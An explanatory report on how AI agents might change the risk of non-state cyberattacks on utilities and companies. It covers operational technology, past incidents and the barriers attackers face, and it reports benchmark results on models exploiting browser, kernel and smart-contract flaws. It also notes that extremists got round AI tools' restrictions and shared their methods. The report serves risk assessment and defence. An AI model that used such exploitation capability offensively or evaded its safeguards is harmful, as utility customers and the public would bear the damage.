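# AI agents and cyberattacks on utilities and companies: what the evidence shows about the risk from non-state groups

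## What utilities and companies run, and what an attack involves

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter or disrupt someone else's computers without permission, usually to steal information, extort money or stop a service. Utilities, which supply water, electricity and gas, face cyberattacks as other companies do, but their computers also control pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Attackers and defenders can now both use AI agents. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that uses tools such as a command line to work through many steps on its own toward a goal someone gave it. Finding and exploiting a weakness in a computer system has traditionally required trained people, and the shortage of such people is one of the barriers that have limited terrorists, independent activists and many criminals. A capable agent might supply some of the missing skill. How much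 difference that would make depends on the models, on how utilities and companies build their systems, and on what work an attack involves.

### The office network and the operational technology

A water or power utility runs two kinds of computer system. Its information technology (IT) is much like any company's and includes email, billing, customer records and staff laptops. Its pumps and switches depend on operational technology (OT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Ordinary companies also use OT to run assembly lines, and most modern buildings have some form of it for heating, lighting and fire protection.

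The basic unit of OT is the control loop. In a water tower, for example, a sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the set point, a target chosen by an engineer, and sends a command to a pump's motor if the level is too low. The loop repeats for as long as the plant runs, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes, according to NIST. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that follows instructions an engineer has loaded into its memory. Operators watch the process and adjust set points from a screen. Where equipment is spread across a district, as pumping stations and substations are, a control centre gathers readings from every site and sends commands back by cable, telephone line, radio or satellite.

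NIST describes early OT systems as isolated, with specialised hardware and proprietary ways of communicating. Then cheap, standard computers and network equipment replaced much of that hardware, and owners began to link the plant to the office and to the outside. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote with agencies from six other countries, lists the benefits as real-time analysis, maintenance before a part fails, and remote monitoring and administration. A manager can see production from a desk, and a supplier can diagnose a fault without driving to the site. The usual advice is to put a buffer zone with firewalls between the plant and office networks and to give staff separate logins for each. But NCSC warns that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may be missing from the network diagrams.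 Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), adds that engineers designed many OT systems for safety and reliability without giving cyber security the same attention.

Attacks on OT can cause physical harm because the software controls equipment directly. A utility can restore an altered billing record from a backup, but an intruder who changes a PLC's instructions can make a pump run when it should not. The possible incidents in NIST's guide include changes to commands or alarm thresholds that damage equipment or endanger life, false readings that hide such changes from operators, and interference with the safety systems that shut a process down. The effects can also spread to other systems, since a large blackout may stop water treatment and pipelines that need electricity.

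But an intrusion into OT does not have to end that way. NIST advises owners to design plants that can fall back from full automation to manual operation. A waterworks whose staff can open valves by hand may be able to keep supplying customers after losing its controllers, though much depends on whether the staff have practised.

### Why old and flawed equipment stays in service

Office computers last three to five years, but NIST gives the typical lifetime of OT as 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. A plant may therefore still depend on devices built before anyone expected to connect them to other systems.

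Age matters because of how security flaws are discovered and fixed. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working use of a vulnerability. The NCSC also counts ordinary features and user error as vulnerabilities, since an attacker can misuse a legitimate function or a careless password. When researchers or attackers discover a flaw in a product, the manufacturer normally issues a patch, a corrected version of the software, and safety then depends on how fast customers install it.

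Patching office computers is routine and often automatic, but in a plant the manufacturer and then the owner must test the patch thoroughly, because an error could stop the process or make it unsafe. The owner has to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead and sometimes revalidate the whole system afterwards. Some devices have too little memory for modern security software, some run operating systems whose makers no longer issue patches, and some supplier contracts forbid security products from other companies. Even looking for flaws carries a risk, because trying to discover which machines are on an industrial network can interrupt necessary communications, as Michael Assante and Robert Lee point out.

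Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, examined the US government's catalogue of nearly 1,400 vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Manufacturers offered a specific workaround that an owner could use in place of the patch for only 13.4% of them. For the rest, an owner who cannot patch has to devise a protection, most often by isolating the device from the rest of the network. Huff and colleagues estimated that 65.4% of the vulnerabilities affect software that could plausibly be present in OT environments, though that figure is uncertain because a language model sorted the products into categories. Only two of the vulnerabilities were classed under industrial control software; most of the exposure comes from ordinary products used in plants, such as Windows, browsers and firewalls. Of the OT-relevant vulnerabilities, 73.6% can be exploited without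 a user doing anything, such as opening a file.

Many owners seem to do neither. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025), based on scans for 15 common industrial protocols, found that reluctance to install patches was widespread and that known vulnerabilities stayed open for years after disclosure. According to NCSC, obsolete products raise the risk of severe incidents even from attackers with little skill, which is the consequence that matters most for non-state groups.

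### The course of an intrusion

Most intrusions go through the same stages, whatever the target. The attacker first learns what the organisation runs, who works there and which of its systems face the internet, then gets in through a vulnerability, a stolen password or a deceptive email. The first machine is rarely the one the attacker wants, so the attacker moves through the network, collecting more passwords and permissions, until the goal is within reach. Defenders do best to catch this early. An attacker with full access is much harder to detect and remove, according to *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, Highland Council's advice to local businesses.

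A thief is nearly finished at this point, because the files already exist and the attacker can copy them with little need to understand the business that produced them. Causing a lasting physical outage takes more work. The standard explanation is *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015), which divides an attack on industrial equipment into two parts. The first is the intrusion just described, which corresponds to an ordinary breach of an office network. In the second, the attack, the intruder has to work out how the particular plant operates, develop something that will have the desired effect on it, test that on similar equipment, and then deliver it. Testing may require buying industrial hardware, and months can pass between the two parts.

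The difficulty of an attack depends on its aim. Assante and Lee place simple disruption at the easy end of their scale. They rate manipulating a process in a planned way as considerably harder, and doing so while keeping the ability to strike again as hardest. To cause physical damage reliably, attackers must understand the engineering and the safety systems designed to prevent that damage. For this reason, Assante and Lee argue that a well-built industrial network is easier to defend than an office network.

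Their argument assumes that control equipment is not connected directly to the internet, but at many utilities it is, which lets an attacker skip most of the intrusion. An attacker can also stop a physical service without touching the OT if the plant depends on a business system, so NCSC asks owners to check whether the failure of such a system could force a process to shut down. And an intruder who does not know the equipment may break something by accident. "An attack on a utility" can therefore mean anything from a nuisance at one exposed device to planned damage that engineers need weeks to repair, and evidence about one end of that range is of little use for judging the other.

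In 2015, when Assante and Lee were writing, a group had to recruit people who knew the industrial process, or steal documents about it and study them. A language model that can read engineering documents might shorten that study, but it would not by itself provide the documents or a plant to test on.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

When someone asks a chatbot about an error message, they must read the answer, decide whether it is right, type the next command and report the result. With an agent, software runs the command the model proposes and returns the output to the model, which then proposes the next command, for hundreds of rounds if needed. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a benign example, ARCeR, a system that builds practice networks for security training from a plain-language description. Its agents look up the documentation, write the configurations,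 check that the parts are compatible and start the network, which used to require experts and a lot of time.

Whether a model helps a person or acts alone is a matter of degree, but it affects who benefits. When a model helps, the person still chooses the approach, notices mistakes and gets past the points where the model is stuck, so people who already know the work are well placed to benefit. An agent that acts alone needs only a goal and a starting point. That would matter more to a group without skilled members, and to any group that wants to try many targets at once, because copies of an agent can run in parallel while a skilled human can attend to only a few networks. Researchers therefore measure both what an agent completes unaided and uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available, such as search engines and existing hacking tools.

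Either way, a group first needs access to a capable model. It can try to get past the restrictions on a commercial service or use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

### Non-state and state-linked groups

NIST includes terrorist groups among the threats to OT, along with hostile governments, disgruntled employees and other intruders. A non-state group here means an organisation or individual that no government directs: terrorists, criminals, and independent hacktivists, who attack computers for a political cause. A state-linked group presents itself as independent while a government directs, pays or tolerates it. A state can provide salaries, engineers, test equipment and protection from arrest, so what a group achieves with that support is poor evidence of what an independent group could do.

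It is hard to tell state-backed groups from independent ones, partly because governments benefit from the confusion. According to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), CyberAv3ngers became known for ideological messages, as hacktivist groups do, but US agencies have tied it to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces. According to Water Online's *AttackIQ Research Reveals How Iranian Cyber Groups Hand Off Network Access*, a press release from a security company, Iranian espionage groups also break into networks and pass the access to other operators, so the people who break in and the people who do the damage may belong to different organisations.

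Technical traces can show which tools an intruder used but seldom who paid for the attack, and a government's toleration of an attack may leave no trace at all. Officials therefore state what they believe about links to governments, which makes any count of non-state attacks uncertain. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* records that in 2026 Richard Horne, the head of NCSC, reported on more than 200 incidents around Britain's critical infrastructure, and that his agency "believed" around 75% of them had links to states. CPO Magazine's summary of an earlier NCSC review describes certain pro-Russian hacktivists only as "possibly independent".

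### The kinds of evidence

The historical record of attacks is valuable because the targets and defenders were real, but it is incomplete. For example, the UK Government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* covers only the breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report.

Controlled tests of AI agents let researchers give several models the same task and repeat it. But the tests are often unrealistic, mainly because many test networks have nobody defending them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) addresses this by running an attacking agent on the same simulated network with and without defending agents, though such results are still specific to the network and defences the researchers chose.

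Reports of real attacks that involved AI avoid that problem, but the investigator, often the company whose model or product was involved, sees only part of what happened. It can also be hard to tell what the AI contributed and what the human did. Investigation is even harder on industrial networks, which Assante and Lee found typically yield little forensic evidence after an intrusion.

Release dates, prices and test scores can be checked by others, and they show which AI models a group could obtain, but not whether it would use them or use them well. Estimates of the risk come from expert forecasts, mathematical models and trials with human participants. These estimates address the question most directly, but they also depend most on assumptions.

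Researchers can measure patching times and count exposed devices across thousands of organisations, but averages hide the weakest defences. A town waterworks with no security staff can go unpatched for years while the national figures improve. Villadiego, in *How AI protects critical infrastructure from emerging global threats*, notes that the burden of defence often falls on municipalities and local service providers with small teams, though he runs a company that sells security products and has an interest in saying so.

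## What non-state groups have done so far, and what has limited them

Criminals, activists and terrorists have broken into computers for decades, mostly to steal, extort or embarrass. They have seldom interrupted supplies of water, fuel or electricity. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) analysed fifteen publicly documented malicious incidents. The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher, but an attack that cut off a city's water would have been hard to hide.

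### A contractor with a grudge

One man, Vitek Boden, carried out one of the oldest and best documented attacks on a utility. In early 2000 he interfered with the sewage system of Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people in Queensland, Australia. He had spent about two years as site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, the contractor that installed radio-controlled equipment at the district's 142 pumping stations. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down.

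*Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, reconstructs what followed, largely from court records. Boden sent commands by radio from his car, using his former employer's software and equipment. For about ten weeks, until 23 April, pumps failed to run when they should have and alarms did not reach the central computer. Technicians had to travel to the affected stations to correct faults. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel.

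The utility had no cyber security defences or policies. Its staff at first blamed installation errors, and nobody could show that a person was causing the faults until an investigator recorded the radio traffic. Witnesses told the court that the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's own technicians were likely to. The judge sentenced Boden to two years in jail.

Accounts differ on how the police caught Boden. Abrams and Weiss say at one point that it was through a chance traffic stop, but in their detailed chronology he was already under surveillance that night. Computerwoche reports that private investigators working for the utility told the police where he was. If the chronology is right, he gave himself away by coming back repeatedly.

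Boden already had the knowledge, software and equipment that an outside group would have had to acquire. The case shows that an attack can take little money and manpower once one person has those things, but it is poor evidence of what such a group could have done.

### Islamic State's hackers

Islamic State's hacking has attracted more attention than any other terrorist organisation's. Its best-known case, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *ISIL-Linked Kosovo Hacker Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, was a theft of data. In June 2015 Ardit Ferizi, a Kosovan student living in Malaysia, broke into an American company's server and copied its customer records. He gave the details of about 1,300 people who worked for the US military or government to Junaid Hussain, an Islamic State recruiter. In August Hussain published the list with a threat that the group's soldiers would "strike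 at your necks in your own lands". The hack disrupted no services, and the harm was the threat to the people on the list. An American strike killed Hussain that month. Malaysian police arrested Ferizi in September, and a US court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

Even this was well above the usual standard. Sympathisers published at least 19 such lists between March 2015 and June 2016, and some of them only repackaged public information. A US counterterrorism official quoted in iHLS's *How Dangerous is ISIS in The Cyber Domain?* described low-level hacking and a few defaced websites, but nothing critical. Heffelfinger had earlier reached much the same view of the wider movement in *The Risks Posed by Jihadist Hackers*, finding its hackers young, ambitious and largely behind in technical ability.

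It is often unclear whether Islamic State was involved in the cyberattacks linked to it. GNET's *ISIS’s Current Cyber Ambitions* (2026) reports that in November 2014 someone sent custom malware to Syrian activists who had criticised Islamic State. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had only circumstantial evidence that Islamic State supporters were responsible and could not rule out others. The most disruptive attack in Islamic State's name took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air in April 2015. A "CyberCaliphate" claimed it, but the French government has since attributed it to Russian military intelligence.

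### A pipeline that its owner stopped

The Colonial Pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide attacked the company with ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. According to the chief executive's statement to Congress, *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), an employee found the ransom note just before 5 a.m. on 7 May. The control centre ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipe.

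DarkSide had encrypted Colonial Pipeline's office systems. The company shut down the pipeline because nobody yet knew how far the intruders had got and managers wanted to keep the malware out of the operational technology (OT). Staff ran some local lines by hand within hours and began returning the rest to service on the evening of 12 May. The U.S. Department of Energy dates the full restart to 13 May. By then drivers had been panic-buying and there were fuel shortages along the coast. The office systems took much longer to restore. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, the company was still restarting financial systems in June and thought full restoration could take months.

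Blount believed that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account that the company had not meant to leave in use. He paid a ransom of $4.4 million, and the US government had recovered most of it by early June (Tucker and Fox, 2021, *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*). US officials thought DarkSide operated from Russia but said they had no evidence that the Russian government was behind the attack.

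### Activists at small waterworks

Most hacktivist attacks in 2025 disrupted official government websites, according to findings from the security company KELA reported by The Jerusalem Post. KELA, which sells protection against such threats, also expects more attacks on power grids and water plants. GNET describes a move from isolated attacks to coordinated campaigns against whole countries.

A few groups have tampered with small water systems whose controllers were reachable from the internet. In November 2023 CyberAv3ngers disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff switched to manual operation, and customers did not lose water. In January 2024 a group calling itself the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn made a storage tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for less than an hour before the town switched to manual control.

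Both groups presented themselves as activists, but neither seems to have been independent. US agencies tie CyberAv3ngers to Iran, and US prosecutors alleged in 2025 that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded the Cyber Army. The attacks are therefore weak evidence of what independent activists want to do, but better evidence of what they could do, because neither attack appears to have needed much that only a state can provide.

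### The Ukrainian blackouts

The Ukrainian blackouts did need such support. On 23 December 2015 attackers who had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Utility staff restored power largely by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later an attack on a transmission substation near Kyiv left part of the capital without power for about an hour. The attackers had written software that could operate the substation's equipment directly. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks.

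The two state operations were far more sophisticated than anything a non-state group is known to have done to a utility, but they caused shorter interruptions than DarkSide's attack on office computers. Sophistication is a poor guide to harm because the length of an outage depends heavily on what the owner does, and the Ukrainian companies had people who could operate equipment manually. A group without industrial expertise can still stop a service if the owner is unsure enough to shut the service down, but the group can't count on that and has little control over how long the stoppage lasts.

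States also account for many of the less dramatic incidents. According to official British figures reported by RUSI, only about 50 incidents in the year to May 2026 had no suspected link to a state, and some of those were presumably ordinary crime.

### Seven barriers

Seven things seem to have limited non-state groups: technical skill, knowledge of the target's physical processes, equipment to practise on, money and time, the difficulty of keeping a team together without being detected, intent, and fear of arrest or retaliation. Not all of them mattered in every case, and AI is unlikely to affect them equally.

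**Technical skill.** Islamic State's sympathisers announced attacks on governments but then mostly published addresses, which is consistent with a lack of skill. Attacking a small waterworks with an exposed controller took little skill even before capable agents existed. AI could plausibly lower this barrier more than any of the others, because finding a flaw, exploiting it and moving through a network are all done at a keyboard, and an agent can often check immediately whether a step has worked.

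**Knowledge of the process.** Boden had learned the Maroochy system by supervising its installation, and the Kyiv attackers understood substation equipment well enough to write software for it. DarkSide needed no such knowledge. Attackers can learn from a model how pumping stations usually work, but not how a particular plant differs from the usual design. AI might therefore supply some of the knowledge they lack, and more of it for standard equipment than for an old plant that its staff have modified.

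Boden had a controller and a radio of the type the utility used, but most outsiders would have to buy equipment to practise on. A model could help build a simulation, but someone would still have to know whether it matched the real plant. Lack of practice equipment matters much less to a group that would be satisfied with any disruption.

**Money and time.** The 2015 blackout took months to prepare, which a government can pay for. Criminals can cover their costs from ransoms. Terrorists in Europe usually work with far less. The court cases in Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) include one supporter who helped to send €200 to Islamic State and another who sent about $1,700. An agent that does days of skilled work for the price of the computing would cut the cost of labour, which is the largest. It would do less to shorten the waiting, for example for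 a working password.

Larger groups are harder to keep secret because each additional member can talk or make a mistake. Ferizi's messages to Hussain became evidence against him. In Belgium in September 2025, two young men who wanted to build explosives gave themselves away through their internet searches, according to Europol. If an agent can replace two or three specialists, a group can stay smaller. But the developer of a commercial model can see what its users ask for, so a plotter who relies on one risks exposure. Running an open-weight model on the group's own machines removes that risk.

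DarkSide wanted money, Boden wanted revenge on two organisations, and Hussain wanted to frighten people. None of them is known to have intended to cause a long regional outage. Better tools do not give people a motive to attack, although AI-written propaganda might attract recruits who already have one.

**Fear of arrest or retaliation** deters some people much more than others. Boden and Ferizi went to prison and Hussain was killed, but DarkSide's members were apparently beyond the reach of American police, and the Russian officers charged over the blackouts have not stood trial. A criminal who hopes to spend the money has reason to fear prison, but someone who expects to die in an attack has little. Governments that support such groups also have reason for caution, because they may face reprisals. AI has no obvious effect on the penalties, but it might make people feel safer by letting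 them act from far away and with fewer accomplices.

### What terrorist groups have done with AI

Most known uses of AI by these groups are for communication. Europol, drawing on reports from EU governments about 2025, describes terrorists and violent extremists using image, audio and video generators to make propaganda, and chatbots to spread it and recruit. Much of the output was hateful but legal, because most AI tools are trained to refuse illegal requests. Some users got round the restrictions and shared their methods. Europol also reports that people used AI for "preliminary research to prepare attacks", but does not say what kind. It noted a gradual increase in AI propaganda among jihadists, while left-wing and anarchist extremists disagreed about whether to use the technology. The agency's previous report, as summarised in eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*, had already raised concerns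 about recruitment, propaganda, financing and methods of operation.

The acting head of the UN counter-terrorism office described a similar pattern in June 2026, saying that al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their affiliates were using AI and other new technologies to extend their reach, recruit and raise resources, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Global Issues' *Terrorist propaganda is outpacing global efforts to stop it, UN report finds* (2026) covers a UN report that found propaganda is now part of every stage of terrorist groups' work, from fundraising to planning operations.

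Academic researchers mostly expect gradual change. Subrahmanian (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that AI will probably make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier, but will not transform terrorism overnight. In Newsweek Japan's *テロ組織はAIをどう使っているのか* ("How are terrorist organisations using AI?"), Sara Harmouch of George Washington University says that Islamic State treats AI as something to use immediately, while al-Qaeda takes a longer view.

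None of this shows a terrorist group using AI to break into a utility or a company. Writing a recruitment post with a chatbot takes different skills from running an agent against a network, so more of the first is weak evidence of more of the second. Ten years ago, Islamic State's polished videos led many people to overestimate its hackers.

Europol's evidence is also limited. Defence24 complains that the agency's latest report gave terrorist use of AI too little attention. Police might never learn of a failed or undetected intrusion, and a government might record a successful one as ordinary crime. The figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the most capable models of 2026 were released.

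### Unable, or not interested?

Terrorist cyberattacks on utilities may be rare because the groups could not carry them out, or because they preferred other means. If the groups lacked the ability, attacks are more likely to increase as the necessary skills become easier to obtain.

There is good evidence that a lack of ability has limited non-state groups. Europol found that jihadists still discussed complex attacks in 2025 but that a lack of experience or suitable contacts held them back, a finding that covers complex attacks in general and not just cyberattacks. Some groups do seem to have wanted the capability. The Cipher Brief mentions reports that al-Qaeda looked for technically skilled recruits to threaten US networks. It also reports that the CIA judged in the early 2000s that Hezbollah and Hamas had both the intent and the capability to attack American infrastructure. Iran has long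 supported both groups, though, so their capability is weak evidence of what groups without state support can do.

The evidence of a preference for physical attacks is at least as strong for jihadists. In 2015 the intelligence company Recorded Future searched 740 recent Islamic State propaganda and instructional documents and found no mention of "cyber", "cyber attack" or "hacking", according to Hot Air's *Security experts and officials diverge on ISIS as a hacking threat* (2015). A group could keep its plans out of its publications, but Europol's attack figures are consistent with the same preference. EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled terrorist attacks in 2025, including 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, 7 arsons and 5 shootings. None of the reported methods was a cyberattack, although governments did not specify the method in four cases. A knife attack costs almost nothing,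 needs no training and causes the fear that the attacker wants, which a water tank overflowing for half an hour does not.

Hacking skill has also been getting cheaper for some time. Criminals have sold tools and services for years, and a terrorist group with some money could have hired help. SecurityWeek, reporting on a study of Islamic State's hackers by the intelligence company Flashpoint, warned that the hackers' weak abilities could improve quickly if the group recruited or trained better people. About ten years later, there is still no well-documented case of a jihadist group disrupting a utility through its computers. This is some evidence, though not decisive, that these groups preferred other methods rather than lacked access to the skill. Buying from criminals requires contacts and trust, which using an AI agent does not, and Europol found that organised links between terrorists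 and criminal networks were not widespread.

If non-state groups have been limited mainly by a lack of ability, attempts should rise as capable models spread. The earliest would probably be clumsy attacks on exposed equipment by groups that had already shown an interest in hacking, and developers and police would see many failures before a serious success. If these groups have mainly preferred other methods, easier access to hacking skills should change little. Terrorists would go on using AI for propaganda and money, and would turn to utilities only if they expected an attack to bring more fear or publicity for the effort than a stabbing does. The two explanations overlap, since people choose easy methods partly because other methods are hard. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* infers from a model's high scores on hacking tests that large attacks by terrorist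 organisations are possible, but offers no evidence that any of these organisations wants to carry one out.

The main limit probably differs between groups. Jihadists who want casualties already have a cheap method that works, so not many of them may switch to hacking even if the tools improve. Hacktivists already attack through computers, so skill is more likely to limit the independent ones, and AI should matter more to them. The same may be true of some anarchists. The left-wing and anarchist attacks that Europol recorded in 2025 injured nobody and mainly targeted buildings and vehicles. The movement's targets also included telecommunications infrastructure. People who now use arson, and who want to damage infrastructure without hurting anyone, could get much the same result through a computer.

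Europol also describes The Com, a loose online network whose members mostly have no consistent ideology. One branch carries out ransomware attacks and floods websites with traffic, another commits arson, stabbings and murders, and some members want to destabilise society. Canada and Britain have listed groups linked to it as terrorist organisations. Most past groups had either hacking skills or destructive aims, but not both. The Com includes people with each who already know one another, and AI would make it easier for a violent member to carry out a cyberattack without the hackers' help.

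## Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws

Technical skill is the barrier that AI seems most likely to lower, and researchers can test it directly. They give a model a piece of software and check how far it gets in finding and exploiting flaws. During 2026, several groups ran such tests on some of the world's most widely used software, and AI companies had their models look for previously unknown flaws.

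### Finding, proving and using a flaw

A model finds a flaw when it points to a mistake in software that could affect security. It may be wrong, because code that looks dangerous can be harmless if another part of the program blocks the bad input. Researchers usually confirm a flaw with a proof of concept, an input that triggers the mistake and often crashes the program. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, point out that a proof of concept does not show that an attacker could do any harm. To do harm, the attacker needs an exploit, which might let them read private data or run their own code on the machine.

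An exploit that works in a laboratory can fail against a live target. The target may run a different version of the software, the attacker has to reach it, and someone may be monitoring it. A researcher can repeat a failed attempt, but an attacker may get only one. Reliability is therefore often critical for exploits that people buy and sell, as Cheng and colleagues note.

News reports do not always make clear whether a model only found flaws or also exploited them. Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, but it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*. The difference matters less to defenders, who can fix a flaw without building an exploit for it.

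### ExploitBench

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets between reaching a flaw and fully exploiting it. The test, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. V8 is a hard target with several layers of defence. Google has fixed all 41 flaws but still offers $10,000 for each to the first researcher who submits a working exploit.

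The model does not have to find the flaw. It receives a short description, the source code and the patch, and then has 300 turns to build an exploit, with V8's normal defences switched on. A program checks for 16 separate achievements, grouped into five tiers:

- running the flawed code
- triggering the flaw
- gaining some control inside the sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to contain the damage
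- gaining control outside the sandbox
- taking over the program, which ends with running code of the attacker's choice (full code execution).

In Lee and Brumley's May 2026 tests, the eight publicly available models nearly always reached the flawed code, and the better ones triggered more than half of the flaws. None achieved full code execution under the standard conditions, though OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so once when it ran in OpenAI's own software. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws in at least one of three attempts. Its attempts cost about $204 each on average, or roughly $1,400 per exploited flaw, including failed attempts. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, and Lee and Brumley verified the results.

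For one flaw, Mythos Preview produced a more reliable exploit than the publicly known ones. Lee and another expert had once discussed the same plan and dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues compare full code execution on this test to taking over one browser tab, which does not give control of the whole computer.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the test on newer models in July. With their safeguards switched off, the leading US models achieved full code execution on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these models' average score as 76.2%.

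According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the benchmark's usual score is the average share of the 16 achievements that a model reaches. This gives a lot of credit for partial progress, so that score does not mean that the models exploited three quarters of the flaws. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 32% without achieving full code execution on any flaw.

### Newer flaws and other software

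OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% by September. The flaws and their patches had been public for some time, so Astra might have seen material about them in training. OpenAI therefore assembled a second set of 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on these and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which summarizes OpenAI's figures.

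Those percentages may not be directly comparable with the earlier ones. OpenAI describes the results on the newer set in terms of full code execution, which is a stricter measure than the usual score. This could explain much of the drop for Sol, which had scored 78.5% on the original set. It explains less of Astra's drop, because a perfect score should already mean full code execution on every flaw. Either older material had helped Astra or the newer flaws were harder, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

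Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during that test. In separate expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could do such work on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra's published scores come from a version with fewer restrictions than the one ordinary customers get.

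Tests on other software show the same rapid improvement. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time a year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

ExploitGym, a larger benchmark from several universities, contains 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases within two hours each, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In another 69 cases, Mythos Preview broke in without using the intended flaw, which would work just as well for an attacker. The standard version of ExploitGym switches off some defences, so its results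 cannot be compared directly with those from ExploitBench.

Cheng and colleagues also ran a test in which models had to both find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The exploits all became known after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited every contract and took funds worth $35 million, about $15 million more than the next best model. The sample is small, but such contracts would attract criminal groups because a successful exploit produces money directly.

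Benchmark runs can also uncover new flaws by accident. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) tested models on 344 flaws in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. The runs uncovered three new vulnerabilities and led to a $20,000 reward from Google.

The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, which is closer to what an attacker faces. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any task in the top category, "elite". Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model.

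### What Claude found in open-source software

Anthropic has published running totals of the flaws its models found in open-source software, which has publicly readable code and is part of many commercial products. In February 2026 it announced that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In April it began a larger effort using Mythos Preview with about 50 partner organisations. Within weeks, the effort had turned up more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software.

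Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the open-source results up to 22 May. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical, so the model had overrated the severity of almost a third of the real flaws.

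Anthropic (2026) publishes newer figures on a dashboard that tracks the findings of all its Claude models. By 2 November, the models had found 37,966 possible flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 629. In May, the figures were 1,596 reported and 97 patched, according to Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The patched share doubled to about 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled to almost 4,500.

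Not all of those 4,500 are dangerous, or even real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The confirmed flaws include duplicates and some that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). In November the company lowered several totals after finding that it had counted many flaws more than once. The 94.2% may not hold for the remaining candidates, because the firms have reviewed only a sixth of the total and Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious.

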